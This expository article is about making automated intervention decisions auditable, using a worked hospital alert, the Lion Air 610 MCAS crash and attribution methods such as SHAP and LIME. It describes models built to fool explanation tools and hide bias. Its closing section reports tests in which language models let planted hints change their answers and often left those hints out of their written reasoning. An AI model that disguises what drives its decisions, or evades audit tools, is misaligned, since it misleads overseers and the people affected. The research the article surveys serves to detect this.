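# Auditable intervention decisions: revealing the variables behind them and recording their outcomes

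## Automatic interventions and why they need a record

An automatic intervention is an action that a system takes, or recommends to a person, to change what would otherwise happen. For example, hospital software calls a team to a patient whose condition is worsening, a car brakes before its driver does, and a bank's software holds a payment that looks like fraud. Such systems work from incomplete information, often within seconds, and they sometimes intervene needlessly or fail to intervene as harm develops. Patients, drivers, customers and the people who run the system then want to know why it did or did not act. An intervention decision is auditable when enough trustworthy evidence survives for someone to reconstruct and judge it.

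### A hospital alert

One example of an automatic intervention is an alert for patients who deteriorate on a general ward. Once an hour, the software calculates a score from each patient's latest heart rate, systolic blood pressure and blood lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen). The scoring rule is made up and simple enough to work out by hand. A patient gets half a point for every heartbeat per minute above 80, ten points for every millimole per litre of lactate above 1, and half a point for every millimetre of mercury that blood pressure is below 120. Values on the healthy side of these thresholds add nothing. If the score is above 35, the alert calls the rapid response team, the doctors and nurses who go to emergencies outside intensive care.

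The call is the intervention. The scoring rule and its threshold form the intervention policy, which maps the available information to a decision about whether to intervene. Every hourly calculation is a decision point, even if no call follows. The hours without a call matter because a patient the alert missed will appear only in those hours.

Suppose that at 03:00 a patient has a heart rate of 100, a lactate of 4.0 and a blood pressure of 104. These score 10, 30 and 8 points, for a total of 48, and the team comes. All three inputs are influencing variables because the value of each changed the decision or the score behind it. But only the lactate changed the decision. With a normal lactate, the score would have been 18 and the team would not have come. With a normal heart rate it would have been 38, and with a normal blood pressure 40, so the team would still have come in either case. Subtracting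 points is enough to work out each input's effect in a rule like this one, but not in a trained model with dozens of interacting inputs.

A nurse may cancel the call, perhaps because she knows the lactate sample was bad. This is an override, which is a person's rejection or reversal of an intervention. The outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, such as a transfer to intensive care or an uneventful night. The decision record stores the inputs, the policy version, the decision, the reasons for it, the human response and the later outcome for one decision point.

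A hospital that runs such an alert must show the variables behind it to whoever has to respond at the time, and must record the decision and its outcome for whoever reviews them later. A nurse responding at 03:00 has perhaps a minute, and she needs to know that lactate drove the alert and how old the sample is so that she can decide whether to believe it. A reviewer has weeks and wants the full record, including what the nurse's screen showed. A hospital can do one of these well and still fail at the other, for example if the screen clears without saving what it showed, or if the database is complete but little help at the bedside.

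### What people use the record for

People use the record to contest individual decisions, find faults, improve the policy and assign responsibility, and each of these uses has different requirements.

If the alert made no call at 02:00 and the patient's heart stopped at 02:40, the family will ask about that decision. Answering them honestly requires the inputs the software had at 02:00, before any laboratory corrections. Finding faults requires comparing many records. A false lactate result can look like bad luck until the records show forty from the same analyser, which suggests the analyser is broken. Improving the policy also requires outcomes for patients who triggered no call. Someone who wants to lower the threshold from 35 to 30 has to know what happened to the patients who scored between those values.

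To assign responsibility, a record needs times, software versions and the names of whoever set the threshold, cancelled the call or installed last month's update. Using the record this way can make it less useful for diagnosing faults, because staff who expect managers to use a log against them have a reason to write less in it. Air accident investigators commonly keep the two purposes separate. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the crash of Lion Air flight 610, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), includes a notice that it implies no blame or liability and may mislead anyone who uses it for a purpose other than safety.

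### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably, and applies them to software agents built on large language models, which query databases, send messages and make payments on someone's behalf. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone who examines the system afterwards can tell whether it followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, which a system has when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In a hospital, a review committee might carry out an audit after a patient dies, but the hospital must have made the system auditable before the patient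 arrived, because the committee cannot recover a value that the software never stored.

Nian and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule that the system must obey, such as a requirement for human approval before a certain tool runs. An intervention policy, by contrast, maps inputs to decisions. An alert can follow its intervention policy exactly and still break a hospital rule, such as one that forbids calls based on a lactate measurement more than six hours old.

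Nian and colleagues' central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is partly true by definition, because they define accountability as an auditor's ability to reach a verdict from the record. In a looser sense, people quite often hold organisations to account without records; a court may find against a hospital whose notes have gone missing. But such a judgment doesn't establish whether the alert did what it should have done, or help the engineers repair it. In their example, an agent sends an email on an employee's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that it disclosed information it should not have. They argue that in most current deployments, no one could establish with confidence what happened, whether the agent complied or who was responsible. They acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system, and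 that their evidence comes from tools they built themselves. Their definitions hold up without that evidence, but it is less certain that their full framework, or the tests they propose for an adequate record, would work in practice.

Auditability also differs from interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. The hospital's points rule is very easy to interpret, but if the software overwrites the vital signs every hour and stores no scores, nobody can reconstruct the 03:00 call a week later. If the hospital instead used a large neural network and logged every input, every score and the exact model version in a file that nobody could alter unnoticed, a reviewer could establish precisely what happened but might still not know why the network scored the patient as it did.

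Nian and colleagues treat interpretability as largely a matter of record fidelity, the share of required fields that a reviewer can recover for each action. This approach suits agents whose important actions are tool calls with readable arguments. It suits alerts less well, because disputes about an alert are often about why a score crossed a threshold, and the record doesn't include the reason unless someone has computed and stored it. With a full record, a reviewer who has the inputs and the model can still work out reasons afterwards, but they may not be the reasons the nurse saw, if she saw any.

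### Lion Air flight 610

Lion Air flight 610's aircraft recorded the decisive variable in its crash but did not display it in the cockpit. The Boeing 737-8 (MAX) took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 and hit the sea about eleven minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard. Euronews (2019) summarised the official explanation as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

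The intervention came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control software. The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing added MCAS to compensate. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down whenever the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed.

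The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage, but MCAS used only the one that fed the flight control computer in charge on that flight. Pilots could override MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On flight 610 the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

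The pilots had no way to see this. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training, reasoning that it worked in the background and existing procedures already covered a failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the omission, and KNKT found that no meeting minutes formally documented the rationale.

A warning message was missing as well. Boeing's requirements called for every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. The delivered software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had bought and Lion Air had not. Boeing noticed the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The crew had only symptoms to work from: a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and messages that the airspeed and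 altitude readings disagreed.

Boeing argued that the missing message gives only supplementary information and that no checklist requires pilots to act on it. This argument has some merit, because the message would not have explained MCAS to anyone who had never heard of it, though KNKT thought its absence made the fault harder for the crew to diagnose. The investigators' case is stronger for the engineers on the ground, because the message would have led them to a repair procedure that checks the sensor values. The procedures for airspeed and altitude disagreement do not include that check.

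Three days after the crash, searchers recovered the flight data recorder's memory, which held 1,790 parameters and covered 19 flights. KNKT used it to plot both sensor readings, which were 21 degrees apart from the take-off run to the end of the recording. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, there were at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 manual nose-up inputs. The captain trimmed enough to keep the aircraft at around 5,000 feet, then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming this took. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the recording ends one minute after he took over.

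The recorder captured the input, the intervention, the override and the outcome, but less of what the pilots saw. For example, it has no parameter for the flags that replace an invalid speed or altitude reading, so investigators had to infer those flags on earlier flights from a saw-tooth pattern in the data.

The investigators also traced the fault to the design. Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less severe grade than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That grade did not require the more rigorous failure analyses, and KNKT concluded that one of these could have identified the dependence on a single sensor.

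An engineer in Denpasar had fitted the left sensor the day before the crash. Company procedure required the engineer to write down the values from the installation test, but the engineer did not, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft. A later trial by Boeing and US investigators indicated that the test could have caught a 21-degree error, but KNKT could not determine whether the Denpasar test had been successful. It concluded that a Florida workshop, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the sensor during a repair in 2017. The FAA revoked the workshop's repair certificate. In a statement that Aviation Today published, Xtra said the revocation did not indicate that it was responsible for the accident.

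Another crew had already landed the same aircraft with the same fault. They flew it from Denpasar to Jakarta on the evening of 28 October, and the control column shook for about 96 minutes. After twelve MCAS activations, the captain recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and switched off its electric trim. When he switched it back on, the nose-down movement returned, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

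His maintenance log entry listed the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator feel system. He left out the shaking column, which he took for a by-product of the other problems, and the trim cutout, the one step that had restored control. The cutout switches were returned to normal after landing, which removed another clue. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air data lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 02:30. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of the logged problems by the next crew before departure.

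The captain had also filed an electronic safety report, which did say that the speed trim system (which included MCAS) was "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30, two hours after the crash. A duty manager who received the same text overnight thought it described a routine technical problem. KNKT attributed this partly to the report's lack of detail and also faulted the airline's training in hazard reporting. Both explanations seem right. A fuller entry would have given the engineer a better chance of tracing the problem to the sensor, but a safety report cannot stop an early morning flight if the safety department does not review it until office hours.

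Boeing eventually changed the policy. After the final report came out in October 2019, the company said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous reading, and would not command more than pilots could override with the control column. By then a second 737 MAX had crashed, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, after another false angle-of-attack reading and repeated automatic nose-down commands.

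## Working out which variables led a model to intervene

A programmer can identify exactly which variables influenced a decision when the policy is a written rule or a points score. The usual tools for large trained models only estimate those variables, and two tools may produce different variables for the same decision.

### Rules and points scores

Many hospital alerts are if-then rules. For example, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that suggests cholesterol screening for men over 35 and women over 45 who have not had it. When the rule fires, the software can save a rule trace, which lists the conditions it checked and the value that met each one (male, aged 52, no screening on file). The trace is exact because it copies the steps that produced the alert. Tracing a rule that did not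 fire shows which condition failed. But a trace cannot show that an input was wrong. On Lion Air flight 610, a trace of MCAS would have listed the left sensor's faulty reading simply as above the threshold.

The hospital's points rule is almost as easy, because its three terms add up to the 03:00 score of 48. But the size of each term depends on the baseline. The rule measures heart rate from 80 beats per minute, while a reviewer might prefer to compare the patient with the average patient on the ward. If ward patients average 5 points for heart rate, this patient's 10 points explain only 5 points of the difference between the patient's score and the ward average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also compares with the average. In a linear model with independent inputs, its attribution for an input is the input's weight multiplied by the difference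 between the input's value and its average.

### Shapley values

Simple terms like these exist only if the inputs do not interact. Suppose the hospital replaces the points rule with a trained model that estimates the risk of deterioration from heart rate and lactate, and calls the team when the risk is above 0.50. An engineer takes one patient whose heart rate and lactate are both high and runs the model four times, once for each combination of the patient's values and normal ones.

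| Inputs at the patient's high values | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Heart rate only | 0.20 |
| Lactate only | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The patient's risk is 0.60 above the baseline of 0.10. Heart rate alone accounts for 0.10 of this and lactate alone for 0.20. The other 0.30 appears only when both are high, so someone has to decide how to divide it between the two variables.

The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper on game theory, is one way to do so. The attribution of input *i* is

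$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* have the patient's values. The bracket is the change in output from adding input *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. In effect, the engineer switches the inputs from normal to the patient's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input makes.

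Two inputs can be added in two orders. If heart rate goes first, it raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.20, a change of 0.10. If it goes second, it raises the risk from 0.30 to 0.70, a change of 0.40. Its attribution is the average, 0.25. Lactate adds 0.20 if it goes first and 0.50 if it goes second, which averages 0.35. The two attributions sum to 0.60, and each includes half of the shared 0.30.

Lundberg and Lee, who call their version of Shapley values SHAP, proved that among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The contributions add up to the output. A missing input contributes zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's contribution does not fall.

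The calculation needs an output for every subset of inputs, which means four outputs for two inputs and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore usually uses a sample of subsets. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that a faster method, TreeSHAP, gives exact values for models built from decision trees.

### Counterfactual explanations

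A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the example, the risk would have fallen to 0.30 with a normal heart rate, or to 0.20 with a normal lactate. Both are below 0.50, so either change alone would have prevented the alert.

The attributions give lactate the larger share, and both results are correct because they measure different things. The attributions divide the rise in risk from 0.10 to 0.70 among the inputs. The counterfactual test checks whether the alert would have gone out without a given input, and here the alert needed both.

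The attributions stay at 0.25 and 0.35 whatever the threshold, because it isn't in the formula, but the threshold does affect which changes would cancel the alert. With a threshold of 0.25, a normal heart rate would no longer cancel it but a normal lactate would. With a threshold of 0.15, neither change alone would cancel it, so a reviewer also has to test the two together. If she tested only one variable at a time, she would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

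An engineer can also calculate Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision instead of the risk. With the threshold at 0.50, heart rate and lactate each get half the credit, but at 0.25, lactate gets all of it. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found the same kind of discrepancy in standard statistical models, where the most important variable, and even the sign of an attribution, could depend on whether they explained the probability, the log-odds or the final decision.

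Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result next time. Counterfactuals are easy to state, but a decision usually has more than one. Under the hospital's original points rule, a lactate of 2.7 instead of 4.0 would have prevented the 03:00 call, and so would a normal heart rate together with a normal blood pressure. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, so somebody has to choose which ones to show.

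### Local surrogate models

Another approach is to fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single decision. The best-known method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the complicated model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

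LIME's coefficients depend on how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If all four cases in the table have equal weight, the fitted coefficients are 0.25 for heart rate and 0.35 for lactate, the same as the Shapley values, but the linear model predicts a risk of 0.625 for the patient instead of 0.70. If the most distant case, with both inputs normal, has zero weight, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.50. The linear model then predicts the patient's risk correctly, but predicts a risk of −0.20 when both inputs are normal. Lundberg and Lee worked out a weighting that always returns the Shapley values, but LIME's standard settings do not use it.

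### Baselines and correlated inputs

Shapley values require the engineer to decide what it means for an input to be absent. The worked example used a normal value, but "normal" could mean the value for a healthy adult, the average ward patient or the same patient yesterday. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from a fixed baseline depend heavily on this choice, and that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Bordt and colleagues constructed a dataset with two groups of people to show how large the effect can be. They explained the same model's decision twice, first using one group as the baseline and then using everyone, and almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other.

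Correlated inputs cause a related problem. Suppose a model uses systolic blood pressure and ignores mean blood pressure, and the two are perfectly correlated. The marginal version of the Shapley value fills in absent inputs from randomly chosen patients. It gives mean pressure no credit, which is right in the sense that the model never uses it. But it also runs the model on impossible patients, such as one whose mean pressure is higher than their systolic pressure. The conditional version fills in absent inputs from patients who resemble this one. This avoids impossible patients but gives each pressure half the credit, because knowing one reveals the other. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that some versions credit inputs the model never uses, and argued that the uniqueness proof means little when so many versions are in use.

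For auditing an intervention, the marginal version seems the better default, since an input the model doesn't use cannot have changed its decision. Sarpong and Commey report that it is also the current recommendation for tabular data, with the conditional version as a supplement when the correlation is structural. However, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the marginal version, now the default in recent releases of widely used software, inflates the apparent importance of correlated variables. That paper derives confidence intervals for the conditional version, but they apply to importance averaged over a population, not to a single decision. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a reader has to know which version a hospital used before interpreting even a zero.

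Correlated inputs also make rankings unstable when engineers retrain a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (free of ties) at once. If two inputs carry much the same information, one training run may rely on the first and another run on the second, so a ranking faithful to each model has to order the two inputs differently. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

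Their remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and report ties where the inputs are interchangeable, which they say brings the rate of flips below 1%. This is a good way to learn which variables matter for a prediction task in general. It is less useful for auditing the 03:00 call, because only one of those models made that call.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which variables ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

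The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which covers US criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on images divided into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

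Sarpong and Commey reply that many of these conflicts are only apparent, because the methods calculate different quantities. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output with the same inputs, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent inputs, then measuring the sampling error. A difference is a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This helps people who read the explanations, but methods that agree can still both be wrong.

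The important property for an audit is faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what drove the decision. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of an opaque model's true reasons to compare against. One common test is to reset an input and check how far the score falls. In the worked example, resetting lactate lowers the risk by 0.50 and resetting heart rate lowers it by 0.40. The inputs rank in the same order as in the attributions, but the amounts differ because each reset removes all of the shared 0.30. Resetting inputs can also create impossible patients, as described earlier.

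Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones. If the attributions hardly change, they cannot reflect what the model learned. This test is worth running even when an explanation looks sensible. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. They found the SHAP explanations of the two hard to tell apart.

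### What attributions cannot tell a reviewer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attributions show how a model would respond if one input changed. For example, a nurse might want to know whether correcting a lactate value from 4.0 to 3.6 would lower the predicted risk.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline (Caraker and colleagues use the word for a ranking without ties). A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from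 the baseline to the input.

Suppose a reviewer uses lactate's attribution to guess whether the risk rises or falls as lactate increases slightly. Call her chance of being right on the least favourable rising model her specificity, and her chance on the least favourable falling model her sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof relies on a flexible model being able to behave one way for inputs close to the patient's and any other way for inputs further off. For example, one model's risk might climb steadily from a normal lactate up to 4.0, while another's might jump at 2.0 and then decline gently. Both models can give lactate an attribution of 0.35, so the attribution can't be used to distinguish them. The theorem applies only to model classes with this flexibility,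 which include neural networks of moderate size but not the hospital's points rule.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work well on the models people actually train. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested the attributions on 20 examples per network. In two separate tasks, they used the attributions to infer whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

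This theorem is about what methods with both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP, fail to reveal. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise it as showing that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem rules out some common readings of the attributions of 0.25 and 0.35, though it does not make them wrong as a division of the risk. In general, a zero attribution does not imply that a variable has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

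The remedy is to run the model again with the changed input. An engineer needs only one run to learn whether a lactate of 3.6 would have cancelled the alert, but broader questions need more runs. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of models that are sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change too abruptly.

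### Models built to fool the tools

LIME and SHAP both run a model on altered data, which often look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, used this to hide discrimination. They combined models that decided purely on race or gender with a detector trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. The combined model applied the biased rule to real records and a harmless rule, based on an unrelated variable, to altered ones.

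They tried this on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless variable as the most important for every defendant and community in the test data, and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack was less effective against SHAP. With one harmless variable, it displaced race or gender from first place for 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of loan applicants. With two, the rate fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities.

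On real test cases, the disguised models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original biased models, but those built to fool SHAP did so only 75% to 91% of the time. The attack fails if the detector cannot identify altered records, so Sarpong and Commey recommend altering data only in realistic ways. *SHLIME* (2025) also proposes a defence. A reviewer with the decision records can avoid altered data altogether by comparing real people who are alike except in one variable, because the disguised model still applies its biased rule to real people.

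An organisation can get the explanation it wants without a trick like this. Bordt and colleagues point out that it can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself, and defend each choice as reasonable. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. Bordt and colleagues therefore distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and the receiver of the explanation have opposing interests. For example, a bank that has refused a loan has little reason to choose the explanation that would best help the customer challenge the refusal.

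They conclude that an outside examiner who can run the model should ignore the explanations supplied and test the model directly. This is persuasive for disputes, including those involving hospitals. Nurses and engineers use an alert's explanation cooperatively while they are trying to improve the alert, but the same explanation becomes evidence in an adversarial setting once a family sues. The examiner can still use attribution by calculating her own, with a method and baseline of her choosing, if the hospital has kept the model and the inputs.

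### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should avoid most of these problems by using models that people can understand. She thinks explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model, and that most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable one.

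Defenders of opaque models usually argue that they are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and predictive power. If an opaque alert catches patients whom a points score would miss, patients could die because a hospital insisted on the points score. Bordt and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretable models, add that they know of no research testing such models in adversarial settings.

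Interpretability also does not solve the problem of correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues show that the problem is especially severe for Lasso, a method that produces short linear formulas by dropping inputs. When two inputs contain much the same information, Lasso may keep one and drop the other more or less by chance. A reader can still see from the formula exactly how it produced each decision, but could wrongly infer that the dropped variable is medically unimportant.

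A hospital can measure the difference in accuracy for its own alert without settling this argument in general. If the alert uses a few dozen vital signs and laboratory results, the hospital can build the best interpretable model it can and count how many more patients the opaque model catches. If the difference is negligible, the hospital should accept Rudin's argument, because exact reasons are valuable and it loses almost no accuracy by having them. The argument is weaker for models that read X-rays or free-text notes, because a short formula over pixels or words is unlikely to work.

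### Influencing variables and causes

Even a perfect account of why a model intervened explains only the model's decision, not the patient's condition. High lactate led to the 03:00 call, but it is mainly a sign of the underlying problem, and lowering it would not by itself treat the patient. A model might also learn that patients whose doctors order a lactate test at night tend to deteriorate. The order would then influence the model's decision, even though cancelling the test would not help the patient.

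Sometimes the real cause is not among the inputs. Bordt and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a disease from data such as age and blood pressure. An attribution may point to age when the actual cause is smoking, which is not in the data. Sarpong and Commey report that published papers have nonetheless described attributions as causes, or as the amount by which the prediction would change if an input rose by one unit. Neither interpretation is valid without strong further assumptions.

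Some researchers are trying to build those assumptions in. *cc-Shapley* (2026) addresses false associations that arise because ordinary Shapley values treat the other inputs as merely observed. It instead calculates what would happen if someone set those inputs deliberately. This requires knowing which variables affect which, and that knowledge must come from outside the model. A screen that lists "high lactate" should therefore present it as a reason for the alert, not as a diagnosis.

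### Storing enough to recompute an attribution

An attribution of 0.35 for lactate means little a year later if nobody knows how the software calculated it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions in research, and much of it carries over to a decision record. To recompute the figure, a reviewer needs:

- the exact model version, and whether the attribution explains the risk, the log-odds or the yes-or-no decision
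- the inputs as the model received them, including any that the software grouped together
- the explanation method, its settings and the version of the software that ran it
- the baseline, saved as actual values or as a fixed set of reference patients
- the way the method filled in absent inputs, such as marginal or conditional
- the number of samples and the random seed, if the method used sampling

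The software version matters because an update could change the default settings, and therefore the attributions, even if the model stays the same. Describing the baseline as the "average ward patient" is not enough, because that average will have changed by the time of the review. Without the seed, a sampling method gives slightly different numbers on each run, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied variables. An exact method such as TreeSHAP needs no seed. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the report for a credit model with 14 inputs gives the 1,000 reference cases, states that the calculation is exact, and includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated.

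The hospital should also keep the attribution as the nurse saw it, including any rounding, so that a reviewer can compare it with the recomputed one. For a model with only two inputs, the hospital could also store the four risks in the table. A reviewer could then use those risks and the threshold to work out the attributions and counterfactuals by hand, even if the model no longer ran.

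## When a language model gives the reasons

Suppose the hospital replaces its trained model with a large language model. Every hour, the language model reads the patient's notes, the laboratory results and the hospital's guideline on when to call for help, then recommends calling the rapid response team or waiting. It also writes out its reasons. A nurse can understand these more easily than a lactate attribution of 0.35, but they are harder to trust because the model generates them the same way it generates the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to it.

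### Why there is no short list of inputs

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one night's notes plus a guideline can easily contain several thousand. An engineer could estimate a Shapley value for each token, but the results would be hard to use. In "no chest pain", the word "no" reverses the meaning of the other two and means little by itself. Deleting single words also creates sentences that no nurse would write, much as resetting one vital sign can create a set of readings that no patient could have. Removing larger pieces, such as a whole nursing note, is more useful.

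Language models are transformers, a type of neural network that spreads its computation across many components working in parallel, so their internal workings don't provide a short list of reasons for a decision. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any account of this computation in ordinary sentences has to compress it and leave things out.

The hospital can instead record four kinds of evidence, including retrieved documents and tool calls. Retrieved documents are texts, such as the guideline, that software finds and adds to the prompt. Tool calls are requests that the model sends to other software, such as a query for the latest lactate result.

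| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What information the model had | Which parts affected the recommendation |
| Tool calls and their results | What the model looked up or did | Why it did so, and whether the result mattered |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Whether the recommendation depended on it |
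| Readings of internal activity | An estimate of what the model was representing | Whether the estimate is right, and whether the information mattered |

The prompt and tool calls are exact copies and are most useful for ruling out influences on the recommendation. If neither contains a lactate value, the 03:00 result cannot have influenced the recommendation, even if the written reasons mention lactate. The written reasoning may be only a summary, since some companies that host models don't give customers the full text.

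### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers call the written reasoning a chain of thought. As with attributions, nobody has a list of true reasons to compare it with. The usual solution is to plant one:

1. Ask the model a question and save its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

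The two prompts differ only in the cue, so the cue very probably caused the switch. In the hospital, an engineer could add "the night consultant thinks this patient is stable" to the notes and see whether the recommendation changes from calling the team to waiting.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. Further training that rewarded correct answers brought only modest improvements, which then levelled off.

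Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, and these made a model switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint or had at most mentioned it. (The sixth hint moved the target answer to position A, and it caused only 186 switches.)

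| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

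Models' explanations mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. This is a problem for hospitals, because patients' notes rarely contain improperly obtained answers but are full of colleagues' opinions and earlier assessments.

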